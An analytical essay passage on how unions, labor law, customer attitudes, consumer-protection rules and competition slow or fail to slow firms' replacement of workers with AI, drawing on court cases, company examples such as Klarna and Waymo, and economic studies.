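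This victory was important because it showed that an arbitrator would enforce an AI clause against a finished product. But the ruling came 15 months after the convention. A notice requirement works best if the employer obeys it, since a later ruling can't give the union back the chance to shape the product before its launch.

Some disputes involve AI tools that alter reporters' own words. In 2025 journalists at the legal news service Law360 petitioned against a requirement to run their drafts through an AI program that flagged supposed bias and suggested more neutral wording. In February 2026 the editor of Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* wrote that AI was turning some reporters' notes into drafts, which he estimated gave them an extra day a week for reporting. Its separate unionized newsroom had closed in 2020, and the paper's reporters had no union contract under which to challenge the change,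 although some may have welcomed it.

### A bank that took its job cuts back

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank believed that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, pointing out that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

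Australian employers generally have to consult staff about major changes covered by a workplace agreement, and a redundancy counts as genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The union could therefore make the bank defend its claim about the bot. Without a union, 45 people might have left before anyone checked the bank's announcement against the number of calls.

But the bank backed down because the bot couldn't do the work, so this is a weak example of labor rules slowing the use of capable AI. If calls had really fallen and the bank had consulted properly, the jobs would have been redundant and the law would probably have allowed the cuts. Rules like these can stop a firm from dismissing people before the AI can do their work, but they give less protection once the AI does what the firm claims.

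### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

Chinese law has put more of the burden on the employer. A firm may dismiss a worker with notice if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the employment contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Employers have argued that AI is such a change.

A Beijing labor arbitration panel rejected that argument in a case that city officials published in December 2025. The worker had collected map data by hand since 2009, and the company dismissed him after it switched to automated collection. The panel found that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable event, and awarded him about 790,000 yuan. In a case publicized in spring 2026, a court in Hangzhou ruled for a quality supervisor at a technology company. After AI took over his work, his employer offered him another post at 15,000 yuan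 a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

In practice, these rulings mostly make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, though some headlines presented them as a ban. Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice that. An employee with eight years' service who earns 20,000 yuan a month would receive 160,000 yuan in a lawful dismissal and 320,000 in an unlawful one. If the AI saved the firm the employee's whole salary, the firm would recover the larger sum in 16 months.

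Workers can ask for their job back instead of compensation, which gives the law more force where the job still exists. A firm can avoid a dispute by retraining the employee, offering a reasonable alternative post, negotiating a departure or not replacing someone who resigns. The decisions don't bind other Chinese courts as precedents would in the United States, although officials publish such cases to guide later rulings.

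### Works councils and the right to be asked

In Germany, workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council, which represents all the staff whether or not they belong to a union. Employers have to inform it about planned uses of AI early enough for its views to matter, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Its strongest power is that an employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can track employees' behavior or performance. If they disagree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

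At a German insurer, the works council's veto would cover claims software that records how often each handler overrules the AI. It would also cover planting false refusals to see which handlers catch them, so the council could demand that managers use the results only for training. But a system that settles claims without a handler produces little data about staff, so the veto is weaker when AI replaces people than when they work alongside it.

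In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's request to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The court ruled this way partly because the employer had no access to the data in those accounts and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone.

If handing work to AI is a major change that could substantially harm staff, the council can insist on a social plan, which typically includes severance pay and retraining. The council can delay the change during negotiations but can't forbid it. French law works similarly. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre found that a company had started using new AI tools before its staff committee had finished its consultation, and ordered the company to suspend them until the consultation was over.

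### Few members and empty desks

These protections reach only some workers. About 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and in finance and insurance the share is below 2%. The burst-pipe department would probably have no union. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, but these councils represent a much larger share of employees because large firms are more likely to have one.

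The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026 with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. The paper recommends passing bills such as the PRO Act to make it easier to organize. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on this knowledge. The PRO Act has not become law. Even if it did, a new union would take time to form and win a first contract, and some of its members' work might have moved to AI by then.

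A firm can also shrink its workforce without dismissing anybody. Suppose an insurer promises 1,000 claims handlers that none of them will lose their jobs to AI during a four-year contract. If 8% leave each year and the insurer replaces none of them, about 716 will remain when the contract ends. The insurer will have kept its promise, but the union will have lost more than a quarter of its members before it negotiates again. To prevent this, the contract would have to protect a number of positions, as the dockworkers' crane rule does, and not just the people who hold them.

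There is some evidence that firms adjust this way. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) examined résumés and job postings from about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from slower hiring rather than more dismissals. The firms that adopted AI may have differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused all of the decline. But the pattern matches Rudolf's scenario, and people a firm never hired have no contract or severance and can't vote in its union.

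Finally, a union contract binds only the employers that sign it. A studio that signed the writers' guild contract can't use an AI screenplay to reduce a writer's fee, but a company that never signed it can. If such companies draw viewers away from the studios, the clause will cover less of the industry.

### Do unions slow technology or change how it arrives?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it predates large language models. Doucouliagos and Laroche (2013), in *Unions and Innovation*, combined about 200 estimates from 29 studies and found that unions tended to reduce investment in innovation, though the effect had weakened over time and varied between countries. Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017) compared American firms where a union had narrowly won a workplace election with firms where it had narrowly lost. Three years later, the newly unionized firms had 8.7% fewer patents. Close elections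 are a good way to compare similar firms, but patents measure how much a firm invents, and an insurer that buys its AI from a vendor may never patent anything.

Studies of adoption find smaller or more varied effects. Keefe (1991) found no significant difference in the use of advanced machinery between union and nonunion American manufacturing plants after allowing for size and other characteristics. In Germany, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a works council used less digital technology on average, but where many employees did physically demanding work, the councils were associated with greater use. This makes sense if employees oppose technology that threatens their jobs but support technology that reduces physical strain.

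Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots. This is evidence against the idea that organized workers generally keep machines out. It doesn't show that representatives cause automation, since large, profitable firms tend to have both.

There is better evidence that labor institutions can affect which workers automation harms. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied industrial robots in Germany and found that employees already at exposed firms often stayed and moved to new tasks. Young people entering the labor market found fewer manufacturing jobs, while jobs in services grew. Kaiser's agreement and the dock contract similarly allow technology in and set terms for existing staff.

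None of these machines could direct a firm, and robots that welded car doors left welders plenty of new tasks. If AI could do the new tasks as well, unions would find it harder to win other work for their members in exchange for accepting the technology. Past studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years at firms that still need most of their people, but a poor guide to firms at step 3 or 4.

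### Does protecting workers speed up their replacement?

Employers often object that union protections raise labor costs and so give firms a stronger reason to automate. This is true of some protections. In the earlier invented example, a claim costs $40 to handle with staff and $4 with AI. If a union wins a 15% raise, the staff cost rises to $46, and the saving from using AI rises from $36 to $42.

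*People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found that increases in American minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were in automatable occupations. *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (Presidente, 2023) found that countries with more worker-friendly labor institutions used more robots, especially in industries with large investments that can't be recovered. A strike is particularly costly to a firm when it leaves an expensive factory idle, so the firm has a reason to replace workers with machines.

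Severance pay can give existing staff some security, but it can also give a firm another reason to assign new work to AI. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $80,000 a year and AI would save $72,000 of that. A $40,000 severance payment would delay the gain from replacing the handler by less than seven months. It would also make the insurer more cautious about hiring another handler, since it might have to pay severance again.

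The objection is much weaker against protections that raise the cost of using AI. The writers' clause makes a studio pay the full screenplay fee even if AI has written a draft, so the draft saves nothing on that fee. The Tilly Tax would have worked the same way. If the insurer had to pay $40 into a staff fund for every claim AI settled, the AI's cost would rise to $44 and the handlers would be cheaper. A higher wage alone would have given the insurer more reason to use AI.

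Employers understand this difference, which helps explain why the studios raised actors' pay by 3% a year but refused the Tilly Tax. A charge on AI also has to rise with wages and cover every way of doing the work, or the firm will find the cheapest way to avoid it. The charge raises the firm's costs relative to a rival that doesn't owe it. Unions have usually solved that problem by bringing the rival under the same contract, which is difficult when the rival employs few people who could join the union.

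## Do customers refuse service from AI, and does the refusal last?

Even a company with no union can lose customers who don't want to deal with AI. The research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, while 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor if they found out that a company was going to. Whether they switch depends partly on what they object to.

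### Three reasons to refuse

Three of the home insurer's customers might object to AI handling their burst-pipe claims for different reasons. One expects the AI to misread the plumber's invoice. Another accepts that it would get the amount right but wants to tell a person what happened to the kitchen. The third thinks a machine should not decide whether a family gets its money, however well it decides.

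Better AI removes only the doubt about performance, which has no basis once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the claims handlers and customers know it. Greater accuracy doesn't satisfy customers who want to talk to a person, or those who object morally to AI holding the power to decide.

These reasons are easy to confuse. Someone who hates chatbots because the last three couldn't solve their problem sounds like someone who dislikes machines, but they might accept a chatbot that worked. To measure the dislike of machines separately, researchers have to hold performance constant. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free assessment of their stress levels and told all of them that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of those offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer.

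People can also prefer algorithms to humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making numerical estimates and forecasts followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. An insurer's customers may be happy for software to price a kitchen floor but still want to explain a late claim to a person.

### What Americans would let AI take over

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate doubts about AI's performance from moral objections to using it across the American labor market. They surveyed 2,357 adults, with quotas matched to the census, and collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, about 25 per occupation. Participants rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's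 *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Friis and Riley also built a seven-point scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. A further 12% stayed off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. Clergy scored 5.91 on the repugnance scale, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while switchboard operators scored 2.52 and file clerks 2.17.

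In the remaining occupations, about 30%, people didn't support automation even by a superior AI but didn't rule it out on principle. Some of their reluctance may be a dislike of dealing with a machine, which the study didn't measure separately.

In an insurer's claims department, hardly anyone minds if AI files a plumber's invoice. But the study places fraud examiners among the jobs that people want to keep human even though AI could do them well. Customers might accept an AI that reads the invoice but reject one that accuses them of inflating it.

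Survey respondents said what AI should be allowed to do, which may differ from what they will buy. Someone could oppose AI therapists and still talk to a chatbot about their divorce. The percentages are also shares of occupations, not workers, so a small profession counts as much as a large one.

Moral objections can also fade, though not because of better engineering. The economist Alvin Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, noted that many people once found life insurance repugnant. Even so, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) argues that usefulness and ease of use, the standard explanations for technology adoption, don't fully explain which uses of AI people accept.

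### Telling customers it's a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to receive a sales call from either a person or a chatbot. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

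The chatbot was equally capable whether or not customers knew what it was, but those who knew considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. So customers can keep doubting an AI's ability even when it performs well, at least during a phone call. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, which suggests the effect would be smaller today.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a reply came from AI. For customers who want sympathy, disclosing that AI wrote a reply therefore counteracts the benefit of the AI's skill.

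Companies therefore have a reason not to disclose that they use AI, but they risk losing more trust if someone else reveals it. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less if that person admitted using AI, and less still if a third party exposed them. Workers seem to expect such a penalty. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports a field experiment in which 450 remote workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when their evaluator could see whether they did, and they did worse work as a result.

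People often can't tell AI from humans without being told. Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports a 2025 blind test commissioned by the music streaming service Deezer, in which 97% of listeners couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, about 12% of listeners would have passed by guessing, so they did worse than chance. They may have assumed that most songs are made by humans.

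### Klarna's two freelancers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the usual example of a firm whose customers forced it to bring people back. In early 2024 it announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost, resulting in "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

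Klarna's return to hiring people was small. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the new scheme then had two freelance agents. Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first".

Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 Klarna's chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose 19% over the year, from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active users rose 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. Klarna reported in February 2026 that its headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022, while revenue had doubled.

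It isn't clear how many customers had refused the chatbot. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of a bot that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped and was "on-par" with that for human agents. Both could be true, because the chatbot gets the easy questions and human agents get the angry customers with hard ones. For the same reason, similar satisfaction scores don't show that the chatbot is as good as a human agent.

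The complaints Leggett described concern performance, so a better chatbot could resolve them. Siemiatkowski expects some customers to still want human agents. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, that "people crave human connection" and that a human agent would become "a VIP thing" that customers might pay extra for. Some human service would then remain, but most customers would deal with the AI.

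The language-learning company Duolingo faced a similar backlash on social media in 2025 after announcing that it would be "AI-first". Its chief executive reassured users that it would still hire people, and later partly blamed the backlash for user growth at the bottom of the company's forecast, though daily users had still grown by about 40% in a year. The backlash hurt Duolingo somewhat and may have taught executives to choose their words more carefully, but it came nowhere near making the company reverse its plans.

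### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

At first glance, Deezer's figures suggest that listeners refuse AI-generated songs. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that these songs passed half of daily uploads for the first time in July 2026. By October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, but they made up only 1–3% of streams. Wendel adds that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, mostly automated plays meant to collect royalties. If AI songs get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real listeners' plays of AI songs make up 0.3% of all streams.

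Most of the low listening to AI songs on Deezer probably isn't refusal, because Deezer keeps songs it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and few listeners come across them. Songs by unknown humans mostly go unheard too, so it would be fairer to compare AI songs with those. The figures are better evidence that a platform can limit how many people hear AI music than that listeners would reject it without those limits.

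Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Of the respondents, 80% wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, down from 45% a year earlier. Some 61% would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity. While 74% thought their playlists contained no such songs, nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one. Many listeners who believe they avoid AI music are probably wrong, although these two figures come from different groups and one song in a collection of thousands is enough to count.

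Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from a user's search results. The share of users who turn it on will be much better evidence than the 41%, because they have to tap the switch and they know what they are refusing.

### Paying more to ride without a driver

Driverless taxis are a cleaner test of whether customers refuse AI, because passengers know that no human is driving. They also show the widest gap between what people say and what they do. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, while 61% were afraid to.

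Waymo, which has permits to carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, was then charging more than competitors with human drivers. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected fare data in San Francisco in March and April 2025 and again around the end of the year.

| Average fare in San Francisco | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
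| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

In the spring, a Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber ride. Passengers don't tip a Waymo, and a 15% tip would have brought the average Uber ride to $17.92, reducing the difference to 14%. Riders still paid more for the driverless car, so saving money doesn't explain why they chose it. The data company YipitData estimated that by November 2024 Waymo had about 22% of rides in the part of San Francisco it served, as large a share as Lyft had there.

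Many passengers like riding without a driver because they can take a call or sit in silence, and some women feel safer alone. These passengers would rather be driven by a machine than by a stranger.

The survey can still be right, because it and Waymo's figures measure different people. A company with a few hundred cars in a city needs only a willing minority to fill them, and the high price may only reflect a shortage of Waymo cars. The fearful majority can stay with Uber and never appear in Waymo's figures. Their refusal will start to matter when driverless fleets run out of willing passengers, or when ordinary taxis become so scarce and expensive that the fearful have to reconsider.

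### When distrust changes what a firm does

Customers' distrust of AI constrains a company only if they can tell when it is using AI, can get a human instead and will pay what the human costs. Taxi riders can see whether a car has a driver and can choose one that does, but many turned out to prefer the driverless car. Music listeners usually can't tell whether AI made a song.

Home insurance looks more promising for people who want human service. In the earlier invented example, a claim costs $40 to handle with staff and $4 with AI. If one customer in ten makes a claim each year, human handling adds $3.60 to the average yearly premium, and would add only $4 even if the AI were free. Even customers with a slight preference for human service could afford that. Unlike expected damages, demand for human service doesn't shrink as the AI makes fewer errors.

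It is hard for customers to refuse AI claims handling because they buy insurance long before they see how the insurer handles claims. Comparison websites show the premium but not whether a person or an AI reviews the claim. A customer whose pipe bursts discovers the AI after the kitchen has flooded, when switching insurers won't help with that claim. An insurer could advertise human claims handling, but customers would have to trust that a person handles the claim after they phone it in.

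Human workers are at the greatest cost disadvantage in the jobs people most want to protect from AI. A childcare worker or a therapist sells hours of attention, so wages make up much of the price. If a therapy session costs $150 and a chatbot costs $20 a month (invented figures), someone who finds AI therapy repugnant may still use it because they can't afford a therapist and would otherwise go without. Where licensing laws exist, they protect such jobs better than customers' objections do.

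Customers never see most of a firm's work. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that handling time per case fell by 64% after the cosmetics company gave its human customer advisers AI to work with. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens, and now the adviser types a request. The customer still talks to a person and has nothing to object to, although L'Oréal may need far fewer advisers. Similarly, a friendly employee at an insurer could read out a refusal decided by AI. That would satisfy customers who want to talk to a person, but not those who think no machine should make the decision.

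Customers know even less about how a company is managed. If AI sets the premiums and chooses which regions to leave, policyholders see only a higher bill or a letter ending their cover, as they would under human managers. A large business client could demand to know how its insurer makes such decisions, but a homeowner can't. Distrust therefore does very little to stop a firm from reaching step 3 or 4, as long as it keeps a few people to answer the phones.

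Some customers may also have AI deal with firms for them. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes an assistant the company announced in November 2026, which finds products, compares their prices and buys them for the customer. A customer who shops this way won't notice whether a person or an AI answers, and the assistant has no preference for a human.

### Rights to know and rights to a person

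Some laws make it easier for customers to refuse AI by requiring companies to disclose its use or offer a human alternative. The GDPR's right to human review of some automated decisions is an early example, and several newer laws specifically address customer service.

| Law | What customers get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | In application since August 2026 |
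| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | A human on request if a firm uses chatbots or similar tools before a sale, and in some cases afterwards | Due to apply in member states since June 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically | Due to apply in member states since November 2026 |
| Spain's customer service law | A person on request at large companies and providers of basic services | Adopted in December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt |
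| California's bot law | Protection from bots that hide their identity to make an online sale | In force since 2019 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Notice of AI and transfer to a human agent in the US | Bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, not law |

Giving customers a right to speak to a human does more than requiring companies to disclose that they use AI, because customers can then avoid the AI without switching to a rival with human staff or paying for VIP service. But a company can technically comply and still make callers wait 40 minutes. Spain's law tries to prevent that by requiring companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes.

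The number of jobs such a right protects depends on how many customers use it. An insurer that receives 2,000 ten-minute calls a day needs about 42 agents working eight-hour shifts. If AI answers first and 5% of callers ask for a person, it needs just over two. If the AI is so bad that half of them ask, the insurer needs 21 and has a good reason to improve the AI.

A law can also guarantee that customers reach a person without giving that person the power to decide their case. A homeowner in Madrid may reach an agent within three minutes, only to learn that the claims system has refused a claim for the kitchen floor and the agent can't change the decision. To help customers who object to AI on principle, the law would have to give agents the authority to overturn the refusal and enough time to read the file.

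## Does competition wear the brakes down?

An insurer that keeps its claims handlers has to compete on price with insurers that have replaced theirs with AI, because customers can rarely tell who will handle their claims. Competition can defeat a brake in four ways. Firms that aren't bound by the brake can undercut firms that are. A firm can also move the work to a place with looser rules, lobby to change the rule, or comply in form only.

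### Two insurers

Suppose a rule requires insurer A to have staff handle every claim, at $40 each. Insurer B is allowed to use AI, which costs $4 a claim to run and another $18 in expected damages, lost customers and other costs. B's expected cost is $22 a claim, $18 less than A's.

If one customer in ten makes a claim each year, the difference comes to $1.80 per policy, or about 0.1% of a $1,500 premium. Few customers would switch insurers for that, so B might do better to keep the money. On a million claims a year, it would have $18 million more than A to spend on advertising or better software.

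The pressure is much stronger where the restricted work makes up most of the product. Some insurers hire outside companies to handle claims, and a contractor that charges $40 would soon lose its clients to one that charges $22. The pressure also grows as a firm hands more departments to AI. If B also used AI for sales, pricing and administration and saved 8% of the premium, it could sell the $1,500 policy for $1,380.

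If the rule binds every insurer that sells policies in the state, A and B both pay $40 a claim, and B can no longer undercut A. Customers pay the extra $1.80 a year. But each insurer still has a reason to seek an exemption for itself, because it would gain $18 a claim if it alone could escape the rule. Repeal for everyone would be worth less to them, because competition would pass most of the savings on to customers.

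### The layoff trap

Undercutting can leave a whole industry worse off, because workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this with N equal firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides once what share of its tasks to hand to AI. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does, so AI saves s = w − c per task. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and k is the rate at which further tasks become harder to integrate.

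Workers in the model spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them. Replaced workers recover a share η of their lost wage w through new jobs or benefits. Each replaced worker therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. Because the N firms split sales equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N.

Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms jointly maximized their total profit, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. Firms automate twice as much as would maximize their total profit if there are many competitors and integration costs are high enough to prevent full automation.

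Foresight doesn't stop firms from replacing workers, as an invented example shows. Ten equal firms can each save $30,000 by replacing a worker, but each replacement costs the industry $40,000 in lost spending. A firm that replaces a worker bears only $4,000 of that loss, so it gains $26,000, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. If all ten do it, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales, leaving it $10,000 worse off. A firm that held back while the other nine went ahead would lose $36,000.

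More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would bear all $40,000 and keep the worker. More productive AI also makes it worse, because each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating, but they all do the same and the gains cancel out.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The table applies them to the ten firms, with invented sizes for the taxes and programs.

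| Policy | One firm's gain from replacing a worker | Does it solve the problem in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | $26,000 | No, because people receive it whether or not the firm automates |
| 25% tax on profits | $19,500 | No, because a smaller gain is still a gain |
| Retraining that restores a tenth of the lost spending | $26,400 | Partly, because it cuts the industry's loss per worker from $10,000 to $6,000 |
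| Company shares for workers | Somewhat less than $26,000 | Partly, because some of the profit comes back as spending |
| Agreement among firms | $26,000 for a firm that breaks it | No, because every firm would have to join and keep its word |
| Automation tax of $36,000 per worker replaced | A loss of $10,000 | Yes |

The tax works because it charges each firm for the loss it causes the other nine, ℓ(1 − 1/N). It is a cost brake, much like the Tilly Tax that the actors' union was expected to propose, except that every firm in the industry would owe it. Only the tax works among the six policies considered, but those didn't include a law requiring every firm to keep a certain number of people. In this model, such a law could have the same effect if legislators chose the right number.

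Even the tax only delays the handover of work to AI if AI becomes cheap enough. Once replacing a worker saves $50,000, a firm still gains $10,000 after the $36,000 tax and its own lost sales. The industry gains too, so joint profits are no longer a reason to raise the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then tax profits instead, to pay for a basic income.

The model has only one industry, one period and identical firms. Because it measures money, it understates how much customers benefit from getting more goods at lower prices. It also has no interest rate. Firms that cut wages leave more money with their owners, who save much of it. In a smoothly working economy, interest rates then fall until other people borrow and spend those savings, and total demand recovers. The paper accepts this objection but argues that the loss is real when rates are already near zero or displaced workers can't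 borrow. American rates were well above zero in early 2026, so the argument depended mostly on displaced workers being unable to borrow.

If profits fell across an industry while firms laid off large numbers of people, that would suggest a trap, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. The paper suggests looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, but acknowledges that displacement hasn't yet been large or fast enough for such a test. It mentions that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, but one company's layoffs aren't enough to tell a trap from ordinary cost-cutting.

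### Agreeing to hold back

The ten firms might try to escape the trap by promising one another to keep their workers. At least eight would have to join for the members to benefit, because each replacement saves $30,000 and seven firms would together bear only $28,000 of the resulting loss. Even then, each member could gain $26,000 for every worker it secretly replaced, and its rivals couldn't easily detect the replacements.

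American antitrust law is another obstacle. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say firms could lawfully agree to cap automation, but that is doubtful. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to dangerous structures, but the court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

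On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

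Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down by itself, even though it could lose customers that a joint slowdown would help it keep.

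The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Public replies to an essay may express a shared opinion without committing anyone to anything, and American courts usually require more than similar behavior as proof. The suit is also about developing AI, whereas a promise between insurers to keep their claims staff would be about using it. Insurers have a partial antitrust exemption for business that the states regulate, but it might not cover such a promise.

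Competitors do have lawful ways to restrain themselves together. They may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that reduces competition, and the plaintiffs in the September suit don't dispute this. They may also bargain as a group with a union, because antitrust law largely exempts collective bargaining. Hollywood's studios could therefore agree with the writers that an AI draft wouldn't reduce a writer's fee, although the same agreement among the studios alone might have been illegal.

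### A rule for every seller

A more hopeful view of competition is based on the fact that laws apply to companies whether or not they promise anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control.

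"AI as Normal Technology" argues that competitors cut corners on safety when other people bear the harm, and that this race ends once regulators make firms answer for the harm they cause, through liability, inspections or the loss of a license. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after California suspended its permits. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Carelessness didn't give companies an advantage in this industry, though four companies (the other is Tesla) are a small sample and Waymo also had a rich parent company.

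Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. A car crash is obvious and people quickly connect it with the manufacturer, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Regulators were slow to act, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on such algorithms. Harm from insurance decisions is harder to see than a car crash but easier to see than harm from social media. A customer knows that the insurer refused to pay for the kitchen floor, but may not know that the refusal was wrong or that thousands of others received one like it.

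They also doubt that countries will race to loosen their safety rules, because a country that allows careless use suffers most of the resulting accidents. They compare AI to nuclear power, which provoked a backlash in many countries and no arms race. This argument is good for accidents at home but weaker for work whose results cross borders, since a country might gain export income from AI-run firms whose mistakes harm customers elsewhere.

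The argument mostly concerns safe use, which doesn't always require people to make the decisions. Liability, for example, stops favoring staff once AI makes fewer mistakes than they do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human approval of every decision will either become a formality or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs, and expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. A claims department at step 3 with good audits might meet their standard for human control, although nobody there would decide a claim. They disagree with people who fear AI-run firms partly about what counts as control.

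Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their view more than they have changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026, they still listed regulation and the need to reorganize work among the limits on how fast AI spreads. They preferred ordinary lawmaking to emergency restrictions, but complained of "sclerosis in the federal government". They also acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

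The latest installment gives competition a larger role. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims at replacing people and too little at helping them, partly because of economic incentives. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would drive the shift toward jobs in AI control. Both could be true, since firms may want reliable AI and still want as few people as possible supervising it.

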